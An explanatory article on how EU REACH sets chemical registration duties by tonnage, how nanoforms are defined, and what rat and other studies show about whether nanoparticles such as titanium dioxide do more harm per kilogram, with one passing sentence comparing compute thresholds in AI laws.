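# Nanomaterials and the limits of tonnage thresholds, with the comparison to small and distilled AI models

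## Tonnage thresholds in European chemical law and what a nanoform is

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. The legal text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), in force since June 2007. Under REACH, a company that makes a chemical in the EU or imports one has to find out how dangerous it is and report the results to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). How much the company has to find out depends mainly on how many tonnes of the chemical it makes or imports each year.

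Nanomaterials consist of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is around 80,000 nanometres thick. Companies sell many ordinary substances, such as titanium dioxide and silver, both as coarse powder and as nanoparticles. A gram of nanoparticles can be more harmful than a gram of the coarse powder, and since the late 2000s critics have argued that companies can disclose too little about nanomaterials because the law sets its requirements by weight. In 2018 the European Commission rewrote the REACH annexes that list what companies must report, but left the tonnage thresholds unchanged.

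### Who has to register, and for how much

A manufacturer or importer must register a substance before making or importing one tonne or more of it in a year. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains how to apply that rule, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the words "manufacturer", "substance" and "year".

Only companies established in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway can register. A company that buys registered chemicals inside the EU and mixes them into paint is legally a "downstream user" rather than a manufacturer, and has nothing to register. A company that imports finished paint has to check each ingredient, because the duty to register applies to each substance in a mixture. A producer of objects such as toys or textiles has to register a substance in them only if it is meant to escape during normal use and adds up to more than a tonne a year.

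The one-tonne threshold applies to each legal entity per calendar year. If one company runs two plants that each make 0.8 tonnes of a substance in a year, it must register because its total is 1.6 tonnes. If the plants belong to two subsidiaries that are separate legal entities, neither has to register. The total on the European market does not matter, so ten unconnected importers could each bring in 900 kilograms, nine tonnes in all, without registering.

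Some uses don't count toward the tonnage because other laws cover them. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, of which 70 tonnes go into medicines. Only the other 50 tonnes count under REACH, so the company registers in the 10–100 tonne band. A company that makes the same substance in several forms, coarse and fine, adds their tonnages together, which has large consequences for nanomaterials.

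Once a company is over one tonne, its quantity decides how much data it owes. In Article 12 of the regulation the European Parliament and Council tied each tonnage band to a set of annexes, which are lists of required information and tests. The Irish Health and Safety Authority lays the scheme out for companies much as follows:

| Tonnes per company per year | What the company must supply | Chemical safety report |
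|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | Annex VII data | No |
| 10 to under 100 | Annex VII and VIII data | Yes |
| 100 to under 1,000 | Annex VII and VIII data, plus testing proposals under Annex IX | Yes |
| 1,000 or more | Annex VII and VIII data, plus testing proposals under Annexes IX and X | Yes |

The annexes' requirements accumulate as a company makes or imports more of a substance. Annex VII covers basic physical and chemical properties, a test for gene mutations in bacteria, and short tests on water fleas and algae. Annex VIII adds a 28-day repeated-dose study in animals and a short-term test on fish. Annex IX adds a 90-day animal study and longer tests on water fleas. If a test required by Annex IX or X is still missing, the company must submit a proposal and wait for ECHA's decision before commissioning it.

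These lists are minimums. Whatever its tonnage, a company that registers a substance must also gather and submit the relevant information that already exists on it. Companies that register the same substance do so jointly and share their data, which saves money and reduces animal testing.

The requirements in the bottom band are lighter for many substances that were on the European market before REACH. A company registering 1 to 10 tonnes of such a substance needs to supply only the physical and chemical data, with no toxicity tests, unless the substance meets a criterion in Annex III. One criterion is a prediction that the substance causes cancer, gene mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists and builds up in living things. Another is a predicted health or environmental hazard combined with widespread use, especially in consumer products.

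A company that makes at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must write a chemical safety report, in which it uses its data to reach a conclusion about safety. It assesses the hazards to people and the environment and works out a "derived no-effect level", an exposure below which it expects no harm to people. If the substance is hazardous, the company must also estimate how much workers, consumers and the environment will be exposed to it in each use, and show that those exposures are under control.

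### Why the legislators chose weight

In Recital 34, one of the numbered reasons at the front of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council tie the data requirements to volume because volumes give an "indication of the potential for exposure of man and the environment". The more of a substance a company makes, the more of it will probably end up in air, water, workplaces and homes. Regulators can use tonnage from the start to decide which substances to test first, whereas nobody knows how toxic a substance is until it is tested.

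Under Recital 25, companies should have to assess risks only above a certain volume, so that they can bear the cost. An animal study costs the same however little of the chemical a company sells. If a set of tests cost €100,000 (an invented figure), it would add €100 a kilogram when spread over one tonne, which could make the product too expensive to sell, but only ten cents a kilogram over 1,000 tonnes. According to Recital 28, scientific research normally takes place below one tonne a year, so the threshold also excludes laboratories without a special exemption.

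Weight has a practical advantage as well. Companies buy, ship and invoice chemicals by the kilogram, and most already have the weights in their records. ECHA tells companies to multiply the weight of an imported mixture by the fraction of the substance in it, which they can often find on the safety data sheet. An inspector can check that calculation much more easily than a count of particles.

One tonne is not a natural boundary. The directive that governed new substances before REACH required companies to notify them from 10 kilograms, according to the European Commission's *Nanomaterials in REACH* (2008). The legislators also knew that tonnage is a loose guide to exposure. They reduced the requirements for intermediates, chemicals that a factory turns into something else, if the factory keeps them under strictly controlled conditions, since thousands of tonnes inside sealed equipment may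 reach nobody. The Annex III test makes a similar adjustment for hazard. If a substance is predicted to be hazardous, a small-volume registrant must provide toxicity tests it could otherwise skip. But the test applies only above one tonne. Below that, a company has no registration duty under REACH however potent the substance, although a separate EU law on classification and labelling requires companies to notify ECHA of hazardous substances they sell at any tonnage.

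### Particles, aggregates and nanoforms

REACH had no definition of a nanomaterial for its first decade. In its 2008 paper, the Commission held that the law covered substances "in whatever size, shape or physical state", and so covered nanomaterials without naming them. As working definitions, it used "nanoform" for a form of a substance with nanomaterial properties and "bulk form" for the forms without them.

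The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) added the legal definition to Annex VI. The definition relies on three other terms. A particle is "a minute piece of matter with defined physical boundaries". An aggregate is a particle made of smaller ones that are strongly bound or fused. An agglomerate is a loosely bound clump whose outer surface area is about equal to the combined surface area of its members. The difference between aggregates and agglomerates matters in a factory or a lung because an agglomerate may break apart again, while an aggregate mostly will not.

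A nanoform is a form of a natural or manufactured substance that contains particles, whether free or bound in aggregates or agglomerates, at least half of which (by number) have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. Because one such dimension is enough, a flake 10 nanometres thick and several thousand wide qualifies, as does a long fibre 20 nanometres across. The Commission also named fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes in the definition, since some of these have dimensions below 1 nanometre and would otherwise be excluded.

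The words about aggregates matter in practice because many commercial nanomaterials leave the factory as clusters thousands of nanometres wide, which look like an ordinary fine powder under a modest microscope. Annex VI requires the manufacturer to look at the particles that make up the clusters, so a five-micrometre aggregate of fused 20-nanometre grains counts as nano. The 2008 paper's reason for this approach is that such clusters may keep some of the behaviour of their smaller units, for example because of their increased surface area.

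A bulk form is a substance in particles or pieces too large to meet this definition. The boundary is precise but somewhat arbitrary. A powder with 51% of its particles under 100 nanometres is a nanoform and one with 49% is not, though the two would probably differ little in a toxicity test. One substance can also have many nanoforms, which differ in size distribution, shape, surface area or coating. Companies may group those that are alike enough to assess together into a "set of similar nanoforms".

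### Counting particles instead of weighing them

Annex VI's 50% refers to the number of particles, and the choice between number and weight makes an enormous difference. The mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter:

mass = density × π × diameter³ ÷ 6

If a powder contains 900 spheres 50 nanometres wide for every 100 spheres 1,000 nanometres (one micrometre) wide, it is 90% nano by number. Each large sphere is 20 times as wide as a small one, so if both are made of the same material, it weighs 20³ = 8,000 times as much. If a small sphere weighs one unit, the small spheres together weigh 900 units and the large ones 800,000, so the nano share by weight is 900 ÷ 800,900, or about 0.11%.

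By weight, this powder is coarse with a trace of fine dust, but by particle count it is nano with a few large grains. A legal test based on weight would exclude it, along with almost any other mixture containing a few large grains. To make this powder half nano by weight, a manufacturer would need 8,000 small spheres for every large one. Since the number and surface of particles can affect the lungs more than their weight does, a weight test would miss many of the powders that toxicologists worry about.

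One drawback of counting particles is that a small mass of tiny ones can make a whole batch a nanoform. Mixing just 1.25 grams of the 50-nanometre spheres into 10 kilograms of the one-micrometre spheres is enough, because it brings the two kinds to equal numbers. Manufacturers of ordinary powders can have reason to complain about this. Counting also takes more work than weighing, and the result depends on the method, which is why Annex VI requires companies to describe how they made the measurement.

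Under REACH, companies count particles to decide whether they have a nanoform, but weigh the powder to determine how much they must report about it. One tonne of the nanoform in the 90% example contains about 1.1 kilograms of particles below 100 nanometres, while one tonne of a purer nano powder would consist almost entirely of them. Both count as one tonne for registration.

### The 2022 revision

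The definition in Annex VI comes from an earlier, more general text, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial*. The recommendation was non-binding and was meant as a common starting point that lawmakers could copy into rules on chemicals, cosmetics, food and other areas. It set the same threshold of 50% of particles by number, but allowed one as low as 1% in specific cases where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it.

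The Commission replaced it with its *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). In the accompanying staff document, the European Commission (2022) reports that some stakeholder groups contested particular changes but that a majority supported most of them. The definition still concerns particles and still counts them by number, but the particles must now be solid. The option of a threshold below 50% has gone, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) summarises the three ways a particle can now count: it can have an external dimension of 1 to 100 nanometres, be a fibre thinner than 1 nanometre, or be a plate thinner than 1 nanometre. The fibre and plate conditions use shape to cover the nanotubes and graphene that Annex VI lists by name.

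The French health and safety agency, ANSES (2023), called the new definition too restrictive. It said the definition left out too many nanoscale objects and warned that it could set back the protection of health and the environment. The agency urged the French authorities to press for a broader definition as the EU revised its laws sector by sector.

That revision was slow to come for REACH. In 2022 the Commission planned to update the definition of "nanoform" as part of a wider overhaul of REACH, with a proposal due by the end of that year. In January 2025 Hunt, Kestens and colleagues (2025) were still recommending that the EU revise the REACH term to match the new recommendation, so companies were still working with the 2018 wording. For most powders the two definitions should give the same result, because both use the 50% rule and the 1–100 nanometre range.

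### Which nanomaterials are on the market

The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012) estimated the world market for nanomaterials at around 11 million tonnes a year, worth roughly €20 billion. Carbon black, the soot-like powder that strengthens tyres and colours ink, and amorphous silica, a common filler, made up by far the largest part of the tonnage. Both had been on sale for decades before anyone called them nanomaterials.

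The materials that dominate the safety debate sell in much smaller quantities. They include nanoscale titanium dioxide and zinc oxide, which block ultraviolet light in sunscreens; carbon nanotubes, which go into plastics and batteries; and nanoscale silver, which kills bacteria. The Commission noted in 2012 that the use of some of these materials was rising fast, so its total is best read as a dated order-of-magnitude estimate.

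The Commission also judged that companies make or import most of the nanomaterials under scientific debate in volumes of at least one tonne a year. It expected the rest to be mostly in catalysts, sealed equipment or solid materials, where few people would come into contact with them. But a worldwide figure is a poor guide to who has to register, because the one-tonne threshold applies to each company separately. A material that sells by the hundred tonnes can reach Europe through importers who each handle a few hundred kilograms.

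In much the same way, some AI laws impose duties once a developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

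## Why harm per kilogram can differ between a nanoform and the bulk substance

The legislators behind REACH used tonnage as a rough guide to exposure. This works best when a substance does about the same harm per kilogram in any form. But a kilogram of some substances does more harm as nanoparticles than as coarse powder. Toxicologists can explain fairly well why this happens in the lungs of rats, but they are much less certain how far it applies to people.

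Toxicologists distinguish hazard, potency, exposure and risk. A hazard is a kind of harm that a substance can cause, such as lung inflammation. Potency is how much effect one unit of dose produces. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person, and risk is the chance of harm that results. For example, a worker who empties sacks of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, can breathe in the powder. Someone in a room painted with it breathes in almost none, because the dried paint holds the particles in place. The pigment is equally potent in both cases, but the worker faces a much higher risk because of greater exposure.

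Tonnage does not measure potency. Suppose a nanoform is ten times as potent per kilogram as the bulk form. If the same share of each reaches people's lungs, 100 kilograms of the nanoform do as much harm as a tonne of the bulk form, yet only the tonne triggers registration. Critics of the thresholds start from cases like this, so the strength of their argument depends largely on whether a factor of ten is realistic.

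### Measuring a dose by mass, surface or number

Toxicologists usually express a dose in milligrams. This works well for a chemical that dissolves, since every milligram contains the same number of molecules and all of them can reach a cell. But a cell touches only the surface of an insoluble particle, and grinding a powder more finely puts more of its atoms on the surface without changing its weight.

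For spheres, the amount of surface per gram follows from school geometry. Dividing a sphere's surface, π × diameter², by its mass, density × π × diameter³ ÷ 6, gives the specific surface area:

specific surface area = 6 ÷ (density × diameter)

The surface area per gram of a solid sphere is 6 ÷ (density × diameter). Titanium dioxide has a density of about 4.2 million grams per cubic metre, so spheres 200 nanometres wide have about 7 square metres of surface per gram, and spheres 20 nanometres wide have about 71. So 100 kilograms of the finer powder have the same total surface area as one tonne of the coarser one, roughly seven square kilometres.

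The number of particles changes even faster, because it depends on the cube of the diameter. The choice of dose metric, the unit in which a toxicologist expresses the dose, therefore decides how the two powders compare:

| Dose metric | One gram of 200 nm spheres | One gram of 20 nm spheres | Amount of 20 nm powder that matches one tonne of 200 nm powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 gram | 1 gram | 1 tonne |
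| Surface area | 7.1 m² | 71 m² | 100 kg |
| Number of particles | 57 trillion | 57,000 trillion | 1 kg |

Researchers have to test the powders on living things to find out which metric best predicts lung damage, because they can't work it out from geometry.

Real powders also depart from the formula. Laboratories measure a powder's surface area by how much nitrogen gas sticks to it, a technique called the BET method. For P25, a commercial titanium dioxide with grains of about 21 nanometres, the formula gives 68 square metres per gram, but *Occupational Exposure to Titanium Dioxide* (2011), a bulletin from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reports 48. Grains in a real powder vary in size, and many touch or fuse, which hides some of their surface.

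### Twelve weeks of titanium dioxide dust

Toxicologists were studying particles below 100 nanometres, which they called "ultrafine", long before regulators used the word "nanomaterial". Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2005), in *Nanotoxicology*, presented the older inhalation studies as a foundation for a new field. Günter Oberdörster's group had carried out some of the most influential of those studies.

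Oberdörster, Ferin and Lehnert (1994), in *Correlation between particle size, in vivo particle persistence, and lung injury*, compared two titanium dioxide powders with the same crystal structure but different grain sizes, 20 and 250 nanometres. Rats breathed one or the other for 12 weeks at about 22 to 24 milligrams per cubic metre of air, above the legal limit of 15 for titanium dioxide in American workplaces.

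Grain size also affects where dust lands in the lungs, but these two powders should have landed in the same parts. *Translational toxicology in setting occupational exposure limits for dusts and hazard classification* reports that both formed clumps of almost the same size in the air, 0.71 micrometres for the ultrafine powder and 0.78 for the fine one. Any difference in harm therefore probably came from the grains inside the clumps.

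In a companion paper, *Increased Pulmonary Toxicity of Inhaled Ultrafine Particles*, Oberdörster, Ferin and colleagues (1994) measured 6.62 milligrams of titanium dioxide retained in the lungs of rats that had breathed the fine powder and 5.22 milligrams in those that had breathed the ultrafine powder. The ultrafine dust in the lungs weighed less but had nearly ten times the surface area, calculated by the formula for spheres.

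The ultrafine group also fared worse. Lungs rely on macrophages, scavenger cells that swallow particles and carry them out of the air sacs. To test these cells, Oberdörster and his colleagues gave the rats a few test particles and timed how fast the lungs cleared them. They found a lasting impairment after exposure to the ultrafine dust. In the same rats, cells lining the air sacs had multiplied, and small patches of scarring had begun to form in the interstitium, the tissue between the air sacs. Ultrafine particles had entered that tissue and persisted there.

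The slowdown in clearance follows a separate curve for each powder when it is plotted against the mass or volume of dust in the lungs. When Oberdörster's group plotted it against the surface area of the particles inside the macrophages, both powders fell on a single curve, so the surface dose predicted the effect whatever the grain size. In another abstract, Oberdörster reports that inflammation also correlated better with surface area than with mass, volume or number. He adds that ultrafine particles also cause more harm because they get into the interstitium more easily.

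The inflammation lessened over the year after exposure ended, so at least some of it was reversible. A third group of rats breathed cristobalite, a crystalline form of silica, in grains of 800 nanometres. They retained only 0.34 milligrams, a fifteenth of the retained mass of ultrafine titanium dioxide, but still developed strong inflammation. Grains that large have little surface per gram, so the chemistry of their surface must account for the effect. Later comparisons also found that crystalline silica inflamed rat lungs more than the same surface area of titanium dioxide did.

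### Lung tumours after two years

NIOSH extended the comparison to cancer by combining experiments in which rats breathed titanium dioxide for two years. In one, Lee and colleagues (1985) gave rats fine powder at 10, 50 or 250 milligrams per cubic metre for six hours a day, and found excess lung tumours only at 250. In another, Heinrich and colleagues (1995) gave 100 female rats ultrafine P25 at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre for 18 hours a day. Nineteen developed lung tumours, compared with one of 217 rats that breathed clean air. These counts leave out keratin cysts, growths that many pathologists consider irrelevant to people.

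The concentrations in the air are hard to compare because the hours differed, so NIOSH used the amount of dust left in the lungs. Dividing its figures by the weight of the rats' lungs, and multiplying by each powder's surface area per gram, gives this comparison:

| Powder and concentration in air | Rats | Dust per gram of lung | Dust surface per gram of lung | Rats with lung tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
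| Fine, 50 mg/m³ | Female | 55 mg | 0.28 m² | 0 of 74 |
| Fine, 50 mg/m³ | Male | 36 mg | 0.18 m² | 1 of 75 |
| Fine, 250 mg/m³ | Female | 230 mg | 1.2 m² | 14 of 74 (19%) |
| Fine, 250 mg/m³ | Male | 240 mg | 1.2 m² | 12 of 77 (16%) |
| Ultrafine, about 10 mg/m³ | Female | 27 mg | 1.3 m² | 19 of 100 (19%) |

The ultrafine titanium dioxide powder produced about the same share of tumours as the fine one at roughly a ninth of the dose by weight, but the two doses were nearly equal in surface area. The same pattern holds for several other dusts that dissolve poorly and have low toxicity, including coal dust, toner and talc. NIOSH concluded that the cancer risk came from the surface of the particles in general rather than from titanium dioxide as a chemical.

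The evidence for this is weaker than the close match suggests. It includes only one dose of ultrafine powder, which is not enough to draw an ultrafine curve. The studies also used different strains of rat, and Heinrich's group kept its animals for six months after the exposure ended, which gave tumours more time to appear. Experiments on inflammation had more dose groups and supported the same conclusion. After 13 weeks of exposure, rats showed lasting inflammation from fine powder at 50 and 250 milligrams per cubic metre but not at 10, and from ultrafine powder at 10 but not at 2.

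### Where surface area predicts badly

Other groups tested the idea by instillation, which means putting a suspension of particles directly into the animal's windpipe. Sager, Kommineni and Castranova (2008), in *Pulmonary response to intratracheal instillation of ultrafine versus fine titanium dioxide*, examined rats 1, 7 and 42 days afterwards. At equal mass, the ultrafine particles caused significantly more inflammation and killed more cells than the fine ones. At equal surface area, most of the difference disappeared.

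Warheit and colleagues, working with instilled titanium dioxide in 2006 and 2007, had found much less difference between sizes. In one study, 300-nanometre and 6-nanometre powders both caused inflammation that faded within a week. Clumping may explain part of the disagreement. In another of their studies, powders with very different grain sizes all formed clumps of 2.1 to 2.7 micrometres in salt solution. Lung tissue may never touch the grains in the middle of a clump, in which case a dose calculated from the BET surface area would be too high.

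Comparing powders by surface area instead of mass can reverse which one appears more potent. NIOSH describes an experiment by Nurkiewicz and colleagues (2008), who had rats inhale titanium dioxide with grains of either one micrometre or 21 nanometres, and 24 hours later tested how well small arteries in a back muscle could widen. *Nanoparticle inhalation augments particle-dependent systemic microvascular dysfunction* reports that the ultrafine powder was about ten times as potent per milligram. But it had about 20 times as much surface per gram, so the coarser powder was more potent per square metre. The researchers attributed this reversal to the BET method, which counts surface inside clumps of particles.

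Even among low-toxicity dusts, substances can differ in toxicity at the same surface area dose. *Surface area of particle administered versus mass in determining the pulmonary toxicity* compares ultrafine titanium dioxide with ultrafine carbon black. Surface area predicted inflammation better than mass did, but titanium dioxide was more active than carbon black at the same surface area dose.

Toxicologists also disagree about which metric is best. The physicist Klaus Wittmaack reanalysed the rat data and argued that particle number worked better than surface area. Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2007), in *Concepts of Nanoparticle Dose Metric and Response Metric*, replied that number matters, but not as a direct measure of dose. They conceded that each material needs its own curve, and expected the curves for nano-copper and nano-titanium dioxide to fit well but be separate. Other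 researchers analysed a large set of experiments in which dusts instilled into rats caused tumours. Pott and Roller got the best fit from particle volume combined with particle size, while Morfeld and colleagues saw no difference between mass, volume and surface after allowing for particle type and the rats' survival. Ultrafine particles still caused more tumours per milligram in all these analyses, so the dispute is more about why the difference exists than whether it does.

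### Fibres, dissolving particles and coatings

The surface explanation applies to particles that are roughly round, dissolve poorly and have no special coating. Many nanomaterials differ on at least one of these points.

Shape matters most for fibres. Carbon nanotubes are rolled sheets of carbon a few nanometres to tens of nanometres thick, and some grow many micrometres long. In *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity in a pilot study*, Poland and colleagues (2008) injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled ones, or asbestos fibres. The lining of the abdomen resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Within a week the long nanotubes had produced inflammation and small nodules of scar-like tissue, much as long asbestos fibres did. The short and tangled nanotubes produced little. A macrophage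 can't wrap itself around a fibre longer than itself, and its repeated attempts release substances that damage the tissue. The harm also depends on the fibre not dissolving or breaking.

Because the researchers injected the nanotubes, the experiment did not test whether inhaled nanotubes would reach that lining. They also did not follow the mice long enough to look for cancer. But the experiment is good evidence that two nanoforms of the same element can differ greatly in harm at the same weight, and that surface area can't be used to distinguish them.

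When particles dissolve, the harm may come from what they release. Franklin and colleagues (2007), in *Comparative toxicity of nanoparticulate ZnO, bulk ZnO, and ZnCl2 to a freshwater microalga*, grew algae in water containing nanoscale zinc oxide, ordinary zinc oxide or zinc chloride, a salt that dissolves completely. All three halved the algae's growth at about 60 micrograms of zinc per litre. Both forms of zinc oxide had dissolved quickly, and the dissolved zinc accounted for the whole effect, so in this test a kilogram of the nanoform was no more harmful than a kilogram of the bulk form.

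Soluble particles do not all behave alike. Small grains usually dissolve faster than large ones, which matters when there is too little time or water for the large ones to dissolve as much. Schwirn, Tietjen and Beer (2014), of Germany's Federal Environment Agency, point out in *Why are nanomaterials different and how can they be appropriately regulated* that the amount of silver a nanosilver particle releases depends on its stability and the liquid around it. They add that nanoparticles can enter cells and release ions there, or carry in other toxic substances. Researchers have often failed to describe which nanosilver they tested, so their results are hard to compare.

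Manufacturers also coat many particles, for example to make a pigment mix better or to stop it reacting with light. Warheit and colleagues (2005) had rats breathe six versions of fine titanium dioxide for 30 days at a very high dose, more than 1,100 milligrams per cubic metre. A month later, the rats that had breathed the powders coated with the most alumina and silica still had inflamed lungs. *Identification of the mechanisms that drive the toxicity of TiO2 particulates*, a review, lists these coatings as a cause of greater potency, though all six powders had low toxicity.

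Coated nanoforms give less consistent results. In the instillation experiments that Pott and Roller analysed, a water-repellent version of ultrafine titanium dioxide killed rats so quickly at 6 milligrams that the researchers cut the dose to half a milligram. Warheit's group found that two ultrafine powders with silica and alumina coatings caused no more inflammation than fine titanium dioxide, while an uncoated ultrafine powder caused more inflammation for about a week. The uncoated powder also had a different crystal structure, so the coating may not fully explain the difference.

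A coating can also hide the effect of particle size. *Categorization of nano-structured titanium dioxide according to physicochemical characteristics and pulmonary toxicity* compares several titanium dioxide powders three days after instillation. When the researchers left out the coated powder, particle size explained 94% of the variation in one measure of inflammation, the share of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) in fluid washed from the lungs. This strong relationship did not appear when the coated powder was included.

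### Exposure limits that depend on particle size

In 2011 NIOSH used the titanium dioxide evidence to recommend limits for the air that workers breathe, averaged over a working day of up to ten hours. The limits were 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for ultrafine. *NIOSH Releases Two Guidelines for Titanium Dioxide* (2011), in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, noted that NIOSH had never before issued separate guidelines for one chemical according to particle size. The recommendations are not legally binding, unlike the existing limit of 15 milligrams per cubic metre.

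NIOSH began with the rat tumours and expressed each dose as the surface area of the particles in the lungs. It fitted several curves to the data, averaged three of them to estimate the dose that would add one lung cancer per 1,000 animals, and took the lower end of the statistical range to be cautious. It scaled this dose from rats to people by the inner surface area of the lungs, about 0.4 square metres in a rat and 102 in a person. This gave a maximum of 17 square metres of particle surface in a worker's lungs.

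Fine titanium dioxide has about 6.7 square metres of surface per gram, so it would take 2.5 grams in a worker's lungs to reach 17 square metres. Ultrafine powder has 48 square metres per gram, so 0.35 grams would be enough. NIOSH used a computer model of breathing and lung clearance to calculate what concentration in the air would leave those amounts in the lungs after 45 years of work. The results were 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for the fine powder and 0.29 for the ultrafine, which NIOSH rounded to 0.3.

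Different assumptions would have changed both limits substantially. An alternative lung model, based on data from coal miners, would have halved them, and scaling by lung weight instead of lung surface would have made them about four times as high. If NIOSH had aimed to prevent inflammation rather than limit cancer, its limits would have been 0.04 for fine particles and 0.004 for ultrafine. The ratio between the two limits stays near eight to ten under all these choices, but this does not independently confirm the ratio, because NIOSH assumed from the outset that equal particle surface area causes equal harm.

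NIOSH derived its exposure limits from surface area but wrote them in milligrams, because workplaces had no routine way to measure the surface area of airborne dust. It set a different limit for each size class. Companies face a related choice under REACH, which since January 2020 has required them to justify the dose metric they use to assess nanoforms.

For carbon nanotubes, NIOSH's later bulletin *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013) sets a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre, one three-hundredth of the limit for ultrafine titanium dioxide. NIOSH based it on experiments that found inflammation and early lung scarring in rats and mice. It estimated that even at this level, between 0.5% and 16% of workers could develop slight scarring over a working life, but its recommended method could not reliably measure lower concentrations. The two limits protect against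 different diseases and leave different amounts of risk, so they don't show that nanotubes are exactly 300 times as potent, but the gap is far too large for surface area alone to explain.

### Smaller is not always more toxic

In 2009 an EU advisory committee, the Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks (SCENIHR), rejected the hypothesis that "smaller means more reactive, and thus more toxic" because the published data did not support it. The committee accepted that researchers had demonstrated health and environmental hazards for a variety of manufactured nanomaterials. But some nanomaterials are toxic and some are not, as with other chemicals, and it recommended assessing them case by case. The European Commission quoted the committee's conclusion in the 2012 review.

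One of its examples of a nanomaterial with low toxicity was titanium dioxide, for which NIOSH set a stricter ultrafine limit two years later. The two positions are compatible, because a powder can be nine times as potent as another and still have low toxicity if the other's toxicity is very low. Judging how dangerous a nanoform is requires both the potency ratio and the toxicity of the bulk form, since the ratio alone can make the nanoform seem more dangerous than it is.

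The size effect may also depend on how the substance enters the body. Wang and colleagues (2007) fed mice a single very large dose of titanium dioxide, 5 grams per kilogram of body weight, with grains of 25, 80 or 155 nanometres. The mice showed signs of liver and kidney damage, and by some measures the 80-nanometre powder was more harmful than the 25-nanometre one. A single dose that high can't establish much about ordinary diets, but the results don't support applying a size factor from the lung to the gut.

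### Overloaded lungs

Most of the evidence for greater potency comes from rats with a great deal of dust in their lungs, and some toxicologists doubt that it applies to people, mainly because of overload. According to *The impact of coal mine dust characteristics on pathways to respiratory harm*, Paul Morrow proposed that macrophages begin to fail when particles fill about 6% of their normal volume. They then clear the lung more slowly, so dust builds up and fills them further. NIOSH reports that in rats that breathed fine titanium dioxide for four weeks, the lungs took about 68 days to clear half the dust after exposure to 5 milligrams per cubic metre, and about 330 days after exposure to 250.

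If tumours appear only in overloaded lungs, they may result from too much dust of any kind, and the experiment would provide little evidence about titanium dioxide at the levels people breathe. Rats may also be unusually susceptible. Under the same exposure, hamsters cleared the particles quickly and showed little harm. Mice had lasting inflammation but not the scarring seen in rats, and the mice in Heinrich's long experiment had no increase in tumours. However, 30% of the mice that breathed clean air in that experiment had lung tumours, which would have made a small increase hard to detect.

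Studies of workers have not settled the matter either. One large study found that male titanium dioxide workers died of lung cancer 23% more often than the general population, but their death rate from it did not rise with exposure. A second found no link. NIOSH judged that the studies had too few cases to confirm or refute the risk predicted from rats.

NIOSH kept the rat data because human lungs clear dust about ten times more slowly than rat lungs, and some coal miners have carried amounts of dust that would overload a rat. Tests in mice and hamsters have also missed known human carcinogens, such as crystalline silica, that rat tests detected. These are reasonable grounds for caution in setting a workplace limit, but they don't show that a person who breathes small amounts of ultrafine titanium dioxide has a higher risk of cancer. NIOSH thought that very low exposures might add no risk.

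Overload doesn't explain away the size difference, because overload itself depends on particle size. In rats, ultrafine particles slow clearance at a lower mass and a lower volume than fine ones do. Critics of the rat model have a strong case against applying the tumour rates to people, but a weaker one against the finding that particle size changed the rats' response.

### The titanium dioxide case in the EU courts

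The same scientific dispute reached the EU courts over the European Commission's classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen. In 2016 the French agency ANSES had proposed a stricter category, "presumed" to cause cancer in people when inhaled. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, a panel of scientific experts, chose "suspected" in 2017, and the Commission followed it in 2019. The classification covered powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres or smaller, so it extended well beyond nanoforms.

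Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the classification. It found that the Commission had made a manifest error in judging the reliability of a study that the classification relied on. France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended in an independent opinion in February 2025 that the higher court overturn the annulment.

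The judges did not follow her, and on 1 August 2025 they dismissed the appeals, which made the annulment final. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) shows that the case depended heavily on clumping. The committee had needed a figure for the density of the particles. A milligram of solid titanium dioxide takes up about 0.24 cubic millimetres, but twice as much if it forms clumps that are half air. Since overload depends on how much of a macrophage the dust fills, a lower density figure makes the rats' lungs look more overloaded and the tumours less relevant to people.

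The higher court held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. It upheld the annulment on the narrower ground that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. The General Court had also ruled that a carcinogen classification requires an intrinsic property of the substance, and that titanium dioxide powder did not meet this test. The higher court did not examine that ruling because it could decide the case without doing so.

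The ruling removed the harmonised EU classification but did not establish that the powder is safe or address whether ultrafine titanium dioxide is more potent than fine. It weakens any argument that uses the EU cancer label as evidence against nanoforms, because the label no longer exists and was never specific to them.

### Why no single factor converts bulk kilograms into nano kilograms

The claim that nanoforms do more harm per kilogram is well supported only for inhaled particles that are poorly soluble and have low toxicity. In rats, a milligram of these particles does more harm the finer they are, and surface area usually predicts the difference better than mass does. People probably respond in the same direction, since their lungs rely on the same kind of scavenger cells, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

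Even for titanium dioxide, a regulator could not use surface area to set one multiplier for all nanoforms. The nanoscale versions that NIOSH describes have surface areas of 26.5 to 330 square metres per gram, against about 6.7 for the fine powder. If harm were proportional to surface area, a kilogram of nanoform would count as 4 to 49 kilograms of fine powder, depending on the version. Clumping would lower that figure by an unknown amount, and a coating could raise or lower it.

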